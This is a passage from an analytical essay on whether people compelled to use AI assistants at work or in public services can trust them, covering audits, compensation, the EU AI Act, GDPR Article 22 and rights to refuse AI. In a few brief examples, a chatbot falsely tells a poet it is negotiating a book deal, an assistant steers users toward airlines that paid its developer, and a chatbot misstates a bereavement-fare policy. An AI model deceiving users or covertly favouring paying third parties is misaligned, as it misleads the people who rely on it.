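| Her contract allows it, and she complies only because losing the job would mean severe hardship | Not voluntary | Voluntary |
| The quota breaks her contract, but similar jobs are easy to find | Voluntary | Not voluntary |
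| The claimant uses the assistant only because she would otherwise lose her home | Not voluntary | Depends on whether she had a right to another channel |

The last answer depends on which rights one recognises. A strict follower of Nozick might say that nobody has a right to a tax-funded benefit, so the office wronged no one by closing its counter, and the claimant uses the assistant voluntarily. Someone who counts legal entitlements as rights would first ask what the law requires the office to provide.

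Olsaretti's definition fits the objection better because it concerns the pressure on the claimant, whoever caused it. It also shows that the second step wrongly equates having no acceptable alternative with acting because there is none. Two claimants at the same office might both have no channel except the assistant. One thinks the assistant is accurate and the office fair, and would have chosen the assistant over a queue at the counter. The other doubts both and uses the assistant only because she must. By Olsaretti's definition, the first claimant acts voluntarily, and there is no obvious reason to deny that she trusts the office.

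Voluntariness matters more when something goes wrong. Olsaretti makes it a necessary condition for holding people responsible for certain bad consequences of their choices. If Olsaretti is right, the office can't justify making the doubtful claimant bear the consequences of the assistant's mistake by saying that she chose to use it.

The same question applies to each later choice. The quota forces the worker to open the assistant, but it may leave her free to check a refund claim by hand. If she has plenty of time to check and doesn't, she has accepted the output voluntarily, but she probably hasn't if her daily target leaves her no time and she would lose a job she needs by missing it.

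### Choices that only look free

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Eugene Yu Ji argues that a person can have plenty of options, feel no pressure and still not be making a real choice. Ji adapts the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 distinction between opting, converting and drifting in "big decisions", which change a person's life and are hard to reverse. Someone who opts understands that she is taking up one future and giving up others, and makes the new one her own. Someone who converts enters a new way of life under coercion that overrides her agency. Someone who drifts enters it by small steps, without noticing what she is committing herself to.

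Ji claims that AI can make converting and drifting look like opting. If a system ranks careers for a user, she may pick the top one and feel that she chose it, although the system has already determined what counts as a realistic or successful life. Ji calls this the illusion of opting. This illusion depends on how a person enters a future, not on how well it turns out, so someone may drift into a happy life.

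This adds something missing from both Olsaretti's and Nozick's definitions. A user may have many acceptable alternatives and no violated rights, yet still have had little part in deciding what she wanted. A right to refuse wouldn't help her much if the assistant had shaped her idea of what was worth refusing.

Ji also thinks that calibration isn't enough for such decisions. A system might estimate a student's chance of getting into medical school, and a well-calibrated student would know how far to believe it. But she still wouldn't know what being a doctor would mean to her, because the experience may change what she values. Ji wants AI systems to acknowledge that limit. Ji also wants institutions to record the assumptions behind their recommendations and offer second chances to people the recommendations misdirected.

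The argument covers rare decisions about the direction of a person's life, and Ji accepts that predictions can be useful in more ordinary ones. It barely applies to deciding whether to approve a refund or how to fill in a housing form, but it applies better when the consumer asks about changing career.

Ji's two opening examples don't isolate the problem, however. In the first, a chatbot told a security guard and poet in Guangdong that it was negotiating a book contract for him with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who never came. Better-calibrated reliance might have protected him from these false statements. In the second, a student picks computer science because AI has made it look valuable, and AI then changes the market for junior programmers. That could happen to a student who never asked an assistant for advice. The argument is conceptual, and Ji doesn't try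 to measure how often people mistake drifting for choosing.

Drifting into reliance is also hard to use as a warning sign. The consumer came to depend on her assistant one small question at a time, which looks like drift. But Baier observed that trust rarely begins with a decision and often grows slowly and imperceptibly. A test that required people to have chosen the relationship would rule out most friendships.

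### Trust without an exit

Infants are the simplest counterexample to the idea that trust requires the freedom to refuse, because they depend completely on their parents and never chose to. Baier designed her account of trust to include them because she thought later forms of trust grow out of theirs. Nguyen makes a similar point about his toddler, who eats whatever he is given without any view about whether his father means well. *Baier's Hume*, a chapter on her work, connects this starting point in infancy with her silence about choice and deliberation. If the chapter is right, Baier is a poor authority for the claim that trust requires a choice.

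A defender of the objection could limit the claim to adults, since infants can't assess anyone, but patients are harder to exclude. A woman who needs an operation tonight, in a town with one surgeon, can't choose another. She may know that he is skilled and conscientious, and it would be strange to say that she can't trust him because he is the only surgeon available. She might instead be frightened, doubt his skill and consent because she has to. She wouldn't trust him then, but her doubt would be enough to explain why.

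Baier gave a broader reason to doubt any theory that ties trust to free choice. She pointed out that for most of history, women didn't freely choose the relationships that structured their lives. She thought moral philosophers had overlooked this because they modelled obligation on contracts between equals who are free to leave. If trust required the freedom to leave, a wife who couldn't leave her marriage could never have trusted her husband, however well he treated her.

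Baier proposed a test of whether a trust relationship is morally decent. The relationship is bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other learned of that reliance. A person who learns that others are counting on her love or professional pride will probably go on feeling it, but if she learns that they are counting on her ignorance or fear, she will usually try to overcome it.

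The quota worker's relationship with her firm is a poor form of trust. The firm trusts her to process claims with the assistant, and relies on her fear of the penalty to make her do it. If she only nominally uses the assistant, she relies on the firm not noticing. Baier described a marriage with the same structure, in which the husband relies on threats or his control of the money and the wife relies on concealment. Baier thought that something in such a relationship was "morally rotten".

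The consumer's relationship with her assistant's developer can fail the test even though she is free to leave. Suppose the assistant favours airlines that have paid the developer, as in the example from Manzini and colleagues. The developer is relying on her not to notice, and she would start comparing fares if she knew. The patient and her surgeon, however, could pass the test. She relies on his professional pride, he relies on her to follow his instructions afterwards, and neither would mind the other knowing. So the freedom to leave is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decent relationship.

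The claimant's case shows a weakness in the test. Her office can keep running a poor assistant because she has nowhere else to go. She already knows this but can't change it, so the arrangement may continue even when both sides fully understand it. Baier worried about a similar problem. She assumed that people have enough pride to resist once they learn that others are exploiting them, and admitted that without it some horrendous forms of trust might pass the test. The claimant may have plenty of pride but no way to act on it. The freedom to refuse would let her act on what she knows, which is a reason to want it even though trust doesn't require it.

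### Calibrating reliance without trust

The objection is right about the claimant who doubts her office and uses its assistant only because she must. She doesn't trust either of them, so "trusting the assistant to the right degree" is a poor description of what she needs to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be implausible where the conditions for it are missing, as between people who feel only antagonism. An office that has ignored her complaints and closed its phone line may have removed those conditions.

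Most of the research on calibration still applies if trust requires the freedom to refuse, because engineers often don't use "trust" in the philosophers' sense. Their advice can be given without using the word. A claimant can estimate how often the assistant is wrong and on which subjects, then decide how far to act on its output.

A claimant can limit how much she relies on an assistant even if she has to submit whatever it produces. If she sets rent money aside in case the form is wrong, she is relying on the assistant much less than a claimant who submits the same form and then signs a new lease. The office requires both of them to use the assistant, but each still decides how many of her other plans depend on the result.

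A claimant with no savings, no time to appeal and no way to check the form may judge the assistant's reliability perfectly and still be unable to protect herself from its errors. Only the office, the developer or a regulator could protect her.

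## Why institutions should carry the burden

The claimant who can't check her form, appeal or bear the loss from a mistake needs someone else to make sure the form is right. On the third view, that job belongs to whoever made the assistant compulsory. An employer or public office that requires people to use an assistant should have to show that the assistant is fit for purpose and compensate them when it fails.

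Institutions can test an assistant far better than their users can. Suppose the claimant applies once a year and thinks the assistant's accuracy is equally likely to be 95% or 60%. One correct result raises the probability that it is 95% only from 50% to about 61% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60)), and she may never learn whether the result was correct. The office she applies to handles thousands of applications. By checking 1,000 of them at random, it would usually measure the assistant's accuracy to within about three percentage points.

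Users who can't leave also can't penalize the institution for a bad assistant. In the payoff model, the claimant with no other channel loses 60 points by checking the output herself and ends up with 16 on average, while the office loses nothing from the assistant's errors. If the law made the office compensate her in full for the 200 points she loses on each wrong result, accepting the output unchecked would be worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 to her and checking it would be worth 0.92 × 100 − 60 = 32, so she would stop checking. The office would then lose 0.4 × 200 = 80 points per case on average.

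If the office's own staff checked the output and caught as many errors as she did, the compensation it owes would fall to 0.08 × 200 = 16 points a case. The office would come out ahead if checking used fewer than 64 points a case, and people who work with the rules every day can probably check with less effort than she can. She would then get 92 points instead of 16. Compensation has this effect only if someone notices the errors, so the third view also needs audits and appeals.

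### Assured reliance

Assured reliance depends on outside guarantees, not on beliefs about anyone's motives. Graham (2021), in *Data for sale*, gives the example of a client who hires a lawyer. The client can rely on the lawyer even if she thinks the lawyer only wants the money, because the lawyer's degree and licence are evidence of competence and she can seek sanctions if the lawyer neglects her case.

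Graham argued that patients shouldn't have to trust companies that use their health records. These companies have legitimate aims, such as profit, that may conflict with patients' interests. Outsiders can't easily verify a company's motives, and those motives matter less than a friend's would, because patients mainly want a good outcome. All of this applies to the firm that develops an assistant, but less well to the benefits office. Graham suggests that physicians and health institutions may have a responsibility to act *for* patients, and a claimant could reasonably expect the same from an office that exists to help her.

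Assured reliance is better than submission for a claimant who distrusts her office. She can have good reason to rely on its assistant if an independent body tests it and the office has to correct the assistant's mistakes and compensate her for her losses. But confidence in a system can also be misplaced. In one of Graham's examples, a person believes the result of a home genetic test because she wrongly assumes that companies can sell only reliable tests.

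### Trustworthiness before trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that institutions should worry less about being trusted and more about deserving trust. She wrote in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) that "it would be foolish to aim simply for 'more trust' in institutions". The people whom Bernard Madoff defrauded of billions of dollars needed evidence about his honesty, competence and reliability rather than more trust. O'Neill doesn't think transparency alone provides such evidence, because people may be unable to find, understand or assess what an institution publishes.

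In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), O'Neill said that audits and other systems of accountability have two purposes. They give institutions a reason to behave well, and they give outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. Several of her examples depend on people being free to go elsewhere. Parents who read a poor inspection report avoid the school, which then struggles to fill its places. Investors keep their savings out of a company that lacks a clean audit. The claimant's assistant is compulsory, so a poor report on it would not reduce the number of people applying to the office that uses it. An audit of such an assistant therefore needs a penalty of its own, such as a fine or an order suspending the requirement to use it.

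O'Neill also warned that accountability can backfire. Doctors have to give patients consent forms that many can't understand, and the signature protects the doctor from liability without informing the patient. An employer could do much the same by making staff click through a notice that AI makes mistakes.

### What a compelled user could inspect

Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels (design, organisational practice and third-party governance) because they think evidence from the developer isn't enough on its own. The developer can't test for every way people will use an assistant, and its internal safeguards may conflict with its commercial goals. Outside bodies are needed to check those safeguards, hold the developer to account and give users a way to seek redress.

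Applied to the claimant, the scheme looks like this:

| Level | Evidence | What she could see | What she couldn't easily verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant design | Safety tests, studies of how people use it, monitoring after release | Whether it cites sources, admits doubt and asks before acting | How often it is wrong on cases like hers |
| Organisational practice | Published principles, internal review, testing by a separate team | The principles and any published test results | Whether the developer keeps to its principles |
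| Third-party governance | Audits, standards, regulation, routes to redress | Whether a certificate and a complaints procedure exist | Whether the auditor was thorough and independent |

Most of what she can see shows that somebody has made an effort, but gives little indication of how well the assistant will handle her application. Manzini and colleagues accept that developers often write their documentation for regulators and experts, and that it is a signal of trustworthiness rather than proof. They recommend claims precise enough to be disproved. For example, an advice charity could test the claim "Calculates housing benefit correctly for at least 95% of self-employed applicants" on claimants' behalf, whereas "Suitable for public services" is too vague to test.

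The three levels focus on developers. But an institution that mandates an AI assistant also chooses the product, often supplies the documents the assistant draws on, and decides how much time people have to check its answers.

### "The risk is on you"

*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees as it introduced a new search tool for human resources. Staff could ask about topics like leave and benefits, and the tool returned links, sometimes with an AI-written answer. The researchers analysed search logs from six countries, covering about a year of the old system and two weeks of the new one. They also surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten, six of whom worked on the project.

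One of those six, a product owner, said the company always told users, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you," and wondered how anyone could force staff to use the tool when staff knew they would bear the responsibility. An interviewee from outside the project thought that colleagues "innately trust" internal systems and trust AI too much. Ali and colleagues conclude that some staff trusted answers because they came through an approved company platform rather than because they had checked them. In the survey, 13 of the 25 respondents said they never or rarely clicked on the sources in AI answers, though some may not have needed to for minor questions.

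This evidence is thin because both interviewees were describing other people's behaviour, and 25 respondents can't represent a workforce of that size. The old search system also remained available, so the new one wasn't compulsory. Staff could compare the two systems, which people may be unable to do when they are compelled to use one.

The study is more useful on the problems that staff couldn't fix. Some poor answers came from outdated or badly organised human resources articles, and an employee who checked the source would have found the same problems there. Interviewees also thought the tool suited office staff better than factory workers, some of whom had no laptop. The study didn't systematically include factory workers, but it notes that such people are missing from usage figures, so a company can report high adoption while serving them badly.

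### Complaint when nobody can leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Closing the exit can strengthen voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have been the best critics. But Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the people making them might leave. A claimant who cannot easily leave therefore has little power to make the office listen, despite having good reason to complain.

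Her complaint needs something else to give it force. An appeal does this if a tribunal can overturn the decision and order compensation. A union can bargain over the worker's quota, and its members can threaten to strike. Somebody also has to count the complaints, since each one looks like an isolated mistake to the official who receives it. The office could publish how many of the assistant's results people challenge and how many it reverses. Those counts would miss the errors nobody noticed, so the office should also check a random sample of unchallenged results.

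### Terms for a mandate

The refund firm could keep its weekly quota and still carry much more of the burden. Its rule might include these terms:

- Before the quota starts, the firm tests the assistant on its own past claims and gives staff the error rate for each kind of claim.
- Staff may override the assistant without penalty, so the quota doesn't count accepted recommendations.
- The daily target leaves enough time to check doubtful claims.
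- The firm bears the cost when a worker follows the assistant in good faith and it turns out to be wrong.
- The quota stops if the error rate passes a limit agreed with staff.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* includes similar measures in its training materials. Under these measures, people can pause, override or reverse automated decisions, preset thresholds trigger human intervention, and logs allow outsiders to reconstruct how a system reached a result.

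A right to override an assistant is little use if exercising it is slow. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a three-minute written explanation, a worker who rejects 40 recommendations a day loses two hours, even if no manager reprimands her. The firm has a legitimate interest in identifying staff who keep rejecting good advice, but it can do this by checking a sample of their final decisions for accuracy, without counting how often they disagree with the assistant.

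The equivalent for the housing office would be to honor what its assistant tells people, so that a claimant who misses a deadline because of the assistant's advice keeps her claim. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), ordering the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

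The European Union's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer". The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and changed deployers' duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, it delayed the rules for high-risk systems and softened the duty on AI literacy.

Deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems for them, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This duty isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it covers a general-purpose assistant at work. Since July, deployers haven't had to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level of competence, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

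Deployers of high-risk systems will have much heavier duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, though the Act doesn't require them to negotiate. Providers must design the system so that its overseers can disregard or override its output, but the Act doesn't explicitly ban penalising overseers for doing so.

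The July amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including employment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

An employer's mandate doesn't make a general-purpose assistant high-risk. The classification depends mainly on what the system is for:

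| Use of the assistant | Probably high-risk? | Main duties on the employer or office |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' refund claims | No | AI literacy |
| Answering staff questions about leave | No | AI literacy |
| Evaluating staff or deciding promotions | Yes | AI literacy now, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Assessing eligibility for housing benefit | Yes | AI literacy now, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
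| Helping a claimant fill in a form | Unclear, because the Act exempts some preparatory tasks | AI literacy, and possibly the high-risk duties |

Under the AI Act, an employer that adapts a general-purpose assistant to a high-risk purpose, such as ranking staff for promotion, may also take on the stricter duties of a provider. Data protection and employment law may add further duties. But the Act only requires the refund firm to help its worker understand the assistant, not to show her that it is accurate, so most of the burden remains with her.

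### Averages, captured regulators and complacency

A certificate describes how an assistant performs across many cases, but calibrating reliance requires knowing how well it performs for a particular user and task. Suppose an assistant is right for 96% of employed applicants and 56% of self-employed ones, and nine-tenths of applicants are employed. Its overall accuracy is 92%, a figure that would badly mislead a self-employed applicant. O'Neill makes a similar point about opinion polls, noting that a person's attitude to bank managers in general may differ from her judgement of a particular one.

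Graham holds that a system doesn't deserve confidence if it is reliable for only some of its users. Certifiers could apply this by testing each group and task separately and setting a minimum standard for each. No set of categories will fit every case, though, and the claimant may know something unusual about her own case. She still has to judge how much to rely on the assistant, but she can start from an error rate for people like her.

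Regulators may also come to serve the industry they oversee, or depend on it for expertise. Before the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating part of the work to Boeing's own employees. Providers of most high-risk systems on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses will assess their own compliance. Graham accepts that rules need interpreting and that the public has to trust independent regulators to interpret them, so assurance moves some of the trust elsewhere but doesn't eliminate it.

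A claimant who can't judge the regulator can't judge the assistant either. She is probably safer when auditors, courts, unions and journalists can contradict one another than when she has only the word of the office using the assistant. But a certificate could leave her worse off if a court accepted it as proof that the office had done enough and rejected her claim. Certification should therefore not excuse an institution from paying for its assistant's mistakes.

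Assurance may also make people careless. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, draw on accounts that treat trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. If those accounts are right, assurance that creates trust will reduce checking. This needn't harm the claimant in the compensation example, who stops checking because the office has a reason to check for her.

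The worker's case is harder because everyone else may be relying on her as the safeguard. Ferrario and Loi describe an apparent paradox in which the public can trust AI only if it trusts the people who use AI not to trust it completely. The refund firm might assure its customers that a person reviews every decision, while telling that person that the assistant is reliable. If she caught only 9% of the assistant's errors, the rate Huang and colleagues estimated for one clinician, her review would lower a 40% error rate only to about 36%.

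The firm can test whether its staff catch errors by planting known ones among the claims, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If staff miss most of the planted errors, the firm can't count their review as a safeguard, however well it has trained them.

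## Why refusal should be protected

Audits and compensation may improve the housing office's assistant, but they don't give the claimant a way around it if she has good reason to think it is still bad. The fourth view is that she needs a tolerable way to apply without the assistant, and that the law should guarantee one. People who hold this view can accept that she may form an accurate belief about a system she can't avoid, but they object that the belief is of little use if she can't act on it.

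The payoff model gives a rough value for the option. The claimant with no other channel loses 100 points if she checks the assistant's output, and she thinks the assistant is equally likely to be right 95% or 60% of the time. She accepts its output in either case, so finding out which rate is correct is worth nothing to her. If the office brings back a paper form, which she fills in correctly 80% of the time, it is worth 40 points to her, minus what she loses through travel and delay.

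| Extra cost of using paper | If the assistant is right 95% of the time | If it is right 60% of the time | Value of knowing which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accept (85) | Use paper (40) | 22.5 |
| 20 | Accept (85) | Use paper (20) | 20 |
| 40 | Accept (85) | Use paper (0) | 10 |
| 70 | Accept (85) | Accept (−20) | 0 |

Having the option of a paper form makes it worth knowing how good the assistant is if she would lose 20 points by using the form, but the option makes no difference if she would lose 70, even though she has a legal right to use it.

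### A right not to use the internet

Legal scholars have studied a broader version of this problem. Kloza (2024), in *The right not to use the internet*, observes that people must now, in practice, use the internet to exercise their rights or fulfil their duties. Dao (2026), in *The Right to Remain Offline in the Digital Transformation Era*, defines the proposed right as freedom from being compelled to use online services for those purposes.

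Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk (2025), in *Human Rights and Digital Choice*, derive protection for refusing technology from rights that European law already recognises. The right to privacy protects people who don't want to leave a trail of data, and self-determination covers a person's choice of how to live with technology. Freedom of expression arguably includes the choice of medium. Equality matters because online-only services disadvantage older people, disabled people, and those who live in rural areas or can't afford a device.

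The arguments from privacy and self-determination protect people who could easily go online but would rather not, while the argument from equality mainly protects those who can't. The equality argument is probably harder for a government to dismiss, but it supports a weaker remedy, because the government might satisfy it by helping people use the website.

In *Digital Citizenship and the Right Not to Use the Internet*, Kużelewska, Tomaszuk and colleagues (2026) also argue that a right to use the internet should include a right not to, just as freedom of speech includes the right to stay silent and freedom of religion includes the right to have no religion. But not every right includes its opposite. In *Pretty v. United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life does not include a right to die. Kużelewska and her co-authors themselves cite a comparison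 with children's right to education, which is partly an obligation.

European courts also wouldn't protect every preference for paper. The right to privacy covers only fairly serious interference, and in 1986 the European Commission of Human Rights found that this right didn't entitle anyone to refuse to buy a school uniform. When interference is serious enough, the state has to show that it is proportionate. Jóźwicki and Szoszkiewicz argue in *Non-use of the Internet as human rights enabler?* that a state that can add an online service while keeping the offline one should provide both, since this restricts people least. A government that closed its counters to save money would reply that keeping them open would eliminate the savings. A court would then have to weigh those savings against the harm.

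The 2025 article by Kużelewska and colleagues concludes that existing European rights are enough to protect people who stay offline. Dao, however, finds no binding EU rule that gives them a right to offline access they could enforce in court, so their protection depends largely on where they live. A general right to privacy does little for a claimant whose rent is due and who needs a rule that the office will apply this week.

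### From the internet to AI

A right to stay offline doesn't quite suit a claimant who objects only to AI. She might be happy with an ordinary web form, which the right doesn't guarantee. If she phones the office or posts a paper form instead, an AI system might still answer the call or read the form.

*The Right to Refuse AI* (2026) proposes a separate right to refuse AI, based on environmental protection, human dignity in care and freedom of thought. In medicine, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have defended a patient's right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. *Data over dialogue* (2025) explains that the weak version of this right lets patients refuse diagnosis and planning done entirely by AI, and the strong version lets them refuse any involvement of AI. One argument for the strong version mainly concerns AI's effects on the health system, so it could apply even to a patient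 who expects the AI to diagnose her correctly.

*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) rejects the strong version as too broad and too demanding. It is probably too broad and demanding for a housing office as well, because an office that uses AI to sort its post and plan its staff rota can't handle any claim entirely without AI. But the claimant doesn't need that to act on her doubts. She needs a way to stop the assistant from preparing or deciding her application, and an office could provide that while still using AI for the rota.

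### What existing laws give a person who refuses

Four kinds of law offer something to people in her position or the worker's:

| Legal form | What a person who refuses can get | What she may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Offline alternative | A paper, phone or in-person route | Any limit on the office's own use of AI |
| Right to reach a human | Someone to talk to | Someone with the power to decide |
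| Article 22 of the GDPR | Protection from some fully automated decisions | A way to apply without the assistant |
| Exemption for belief | Permission to work without AI | Protection if she merely thinks the tool is inaccurate |

The strongest offline laws don't require people to explain why they want an alternative. According to the 2026 article by Kużelewska and colleagues, a 2021 decree in Wallonia, Belgium, requires administrative procedures to remain available on paper at the user's request. In Slovenia, individuals can choose between digital and non-digital contact with public authorities, though companies must accept electronic service. Some Swiss cantons have put a right to live offline in their constitutions. Geneva's has included it since 2023 but doesn't specify which forms or counters the canton must keep.

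French law gives less protection. In 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on a challenge to online-only applications for some residence permits. It held that the state may make an online procedure compulsory if people still have normal access to the service. For these permits, the state had to help applicants who struggled online and provide another route for those who still couldn't apply. The ruling doesn't help people who can use the website but distrust it.

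An offline route may also depend on a digital one. Dao reports that Vietnam requires people to verify an electronic identity account even for nominally offline procedures.

Rights to reach a human are narrower. Since June 2026, EU law has let consumers who buy financial services at a distance ask for human help before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards, if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Neither rule covers a housing office. Shany proposes a more general right in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*. In its non-binding 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the White House said that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate".

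### The dispute over Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree. A decision to deny someone housing benefit would qualify.

Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards, and a benefits office would probably rely on such a law.

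Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids these decisions or only lets people object to them. The difference matters because a claimant who doesn't know that software decided her case wouldn't know to object. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, and the court also held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

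The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. It doesn't settle how much the employee must do before the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Reading the file and sometimes disagreeing with the assistant is presumably enough, but approving 200 recommendations an hour probably isn't.

Legislators have also been loosening the rule. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version with one that generally allows such decisions if there are safeguards, but sets tighter limits for sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

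Article 22 applies to the decision on the claim, so even a strict reading wouldn't give the claimant a right to apply without the assistant. It doesn't give the worker a right to refuse the assistant either, because the refund decisions she makes with it are about customers rather than her.

### Exemptions for belief

Two American workers got permission in 2026 not to use AI. Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist software engineer in North Carolina, asked in April, citing environmental and ethical concerns, according to Futurism. Her employer agreed in mid-May.

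Her case partly inspired David Durman, a humanist who edits grant applications at the University of Kentucky. *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Durman objects to generative AI because it can take over people's thinking and decisions, but he does not object to autocorrect. He also cited generative AI's effects on jobs, the environment and human creativity. The university approved his request on 25 September. He may still have to work with colleagues who use AI and attend meetings that involve it. The university says it may review such arrangements as jobs and technology change.

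Nugent (2026) points out in *The right to not use AI at work* that both employers agreed to the requests, so neither case sets a legal precedent. Durman's case is also an easy one, because nobody had required him to use AI. He asked in case the university made it compulsory later. Maus's job is a better test. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* thought engineers might be harder to accommodate than staff who use AI only tangentially.

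In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects a worker whose sincere religious belief conflicts with a requirement of her job. A sincere moral or ethical belief also counts if it plays a similar role in her life. Other members of her faith needn't share the belief. The employer must make a reasonable accommodation unless this would cause undue hardship, which the Supreme Court held in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) means substantial increased costs for that particular business.

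The closest court case concerned a biometric hand scanner. A West Virginia coal miner lost his job in 2012 after objecting to the scanner on religious grounds, and he eventually won more than half a million dollars, HR Dive reports. According to the National Law Review, the company had already let employees with injured hands use a keypad but wouldn't let him do the same. An employer that still processes some refund claims by hand would be in a similarly weak position.

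But Bloomberg Government also notes that undue hardship may become easier to prove as firms use AI for more tasks. Workers may therefore lose this protection as AI becomes harder to avoid.

British law works differently. The Equality Act 2010 protects religious and philosophical beliefs, and courts use five criteria from *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), a case about an employee's belief that people have a moral duty to act on climate change. The belief must:

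- be genuinely held
- be a belief, rather than an opinion based on the information now available
- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life
- be cogent, serious, cohesive and important
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights.

Durman's objection might well pass, because it closely resembles Nicholson's. But passing wouldn't entitle him to an exemption, because British employers have no general duty to accommodate beliefs. He would typically have to argue that a rule requiring AI use disadvantages people who share his belief, and the employer could still defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

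### When the worker simply thinks the tool is unreliable

The refund worker's view fails the second British criterion almost by definition. Her view that the assistant makes too many mistakes is an opinion based on the information now available, and she would drop it if a better version came out. In an earlier case, *McClintock v. Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), a magistrate wanted to avoid placing children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little evidence about the effects. The appeal tribunal held that this wasn't a protected belief.

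American law has a similar gap. FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* tells employers to separate religious objections from personal and political ones. Laws protecting belief therefore give the least protection to workers who would change their minds in response to evidence, as calibration requires, and the most to people whose refusal doesn't depend on how well the assistant works.

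Belief exemptions also poorly suit workers who judge an assistant task by task. A calibrated worker might use it for routine claims and refuse it for unusual ones. If she had asked for a religious exemption, the routine use could make her employer doubt her sincerity. The law firm Seyfarth suggests that if someone used AI to write her exemption request, her employer could explore the apparent contradiction.

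This is a strong objection to relying on belief exemptions, but only a partial one to protecting refusal. Legislators could let workers decline a tool for practical reasons, as they already let them refuse work over some physical dangers. EU safety law protects workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. An inaccurate assistant at a refund desk falls far below that threshold, so the worker would need a new rule, which might let her use another method for any claim if her finished work meets the same standard of accuracy. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act may also protect her if she and her colleagues complain about the assistant together, though the right to complain doesn't by itself let her stop using it.

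### Who pays for the alternative

A parallel channel has fixed costs. Suppose a counter costs £300,000 a year to run. With 20,000 visitors, that is £15 per visitor, but if all but 1,000 move online, it rises to £300. The office will then be tempted to shorten the opening hours, which drives more people away and raises the cost per visitor again. Those who remain may be the people with the least influence over the office.

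Kużelewska and colleagues (2026) consider the worry that a right to do everything on paper could be ruinously expensive. They reply that the right would be limited and proportionate, and suggest putting several public services in one building and helping people with digital forms. They also point out that offline channels are useful when digital systems fail. Sharing a building would reduce the cost per visitor, but a legislature would still have to decide how much to spend on people who could use the assistant but don't want to.

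It could slow the decline by tying the offline service to the digital one. If the office decides online applications within ten days, it might have to decide paper ones within, say, fifteen. Jóźwicki and Szoszkiewicz defend a similar principle. They think introducing optional online voting while closing many polling stations could be disproportionate, because voting in person may become extremely burdensome. Estonia has offered internet voting since 2005 but kept paper ballots for people who prefer them.

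At work, a person's refusal to use AI may burden colleagues. FordHarrison suggests that an employer could shift limited AI-dependent tasks from the objector to other staff. Those staff may reasonably resent it. BambooHR's *Navigating Religious AI Exemptions in the Workplace*, from a company that sells software to human resources departments, reports that HR leaders are largely sceptical of religious exemptions from using AI. Under *Groff*, a burden on colleagues counts as hardship only if it affects how the business runs, and hostility to the worker's religion doesn't count.

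The burden need not be large. Mehta (2026) notes in *Atheist wins "religious exemption" to get out of using AI at work* that Durman's request wouldn't change his own output or stop anyone else from using AI. The firm could also give the objector the claims that need a phone call and give a colleague those that need the assistant. This gets harder as more staff object, or if few tasks remain that people can do well by hand. Nugent imagines one humanist who thinks it immoral to use AI and another who thinks it immoral not to use it where it improves productivity. An employer could accommodate both if they worked separately, but not if they had to write a report together.

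### When everyone else uses AI

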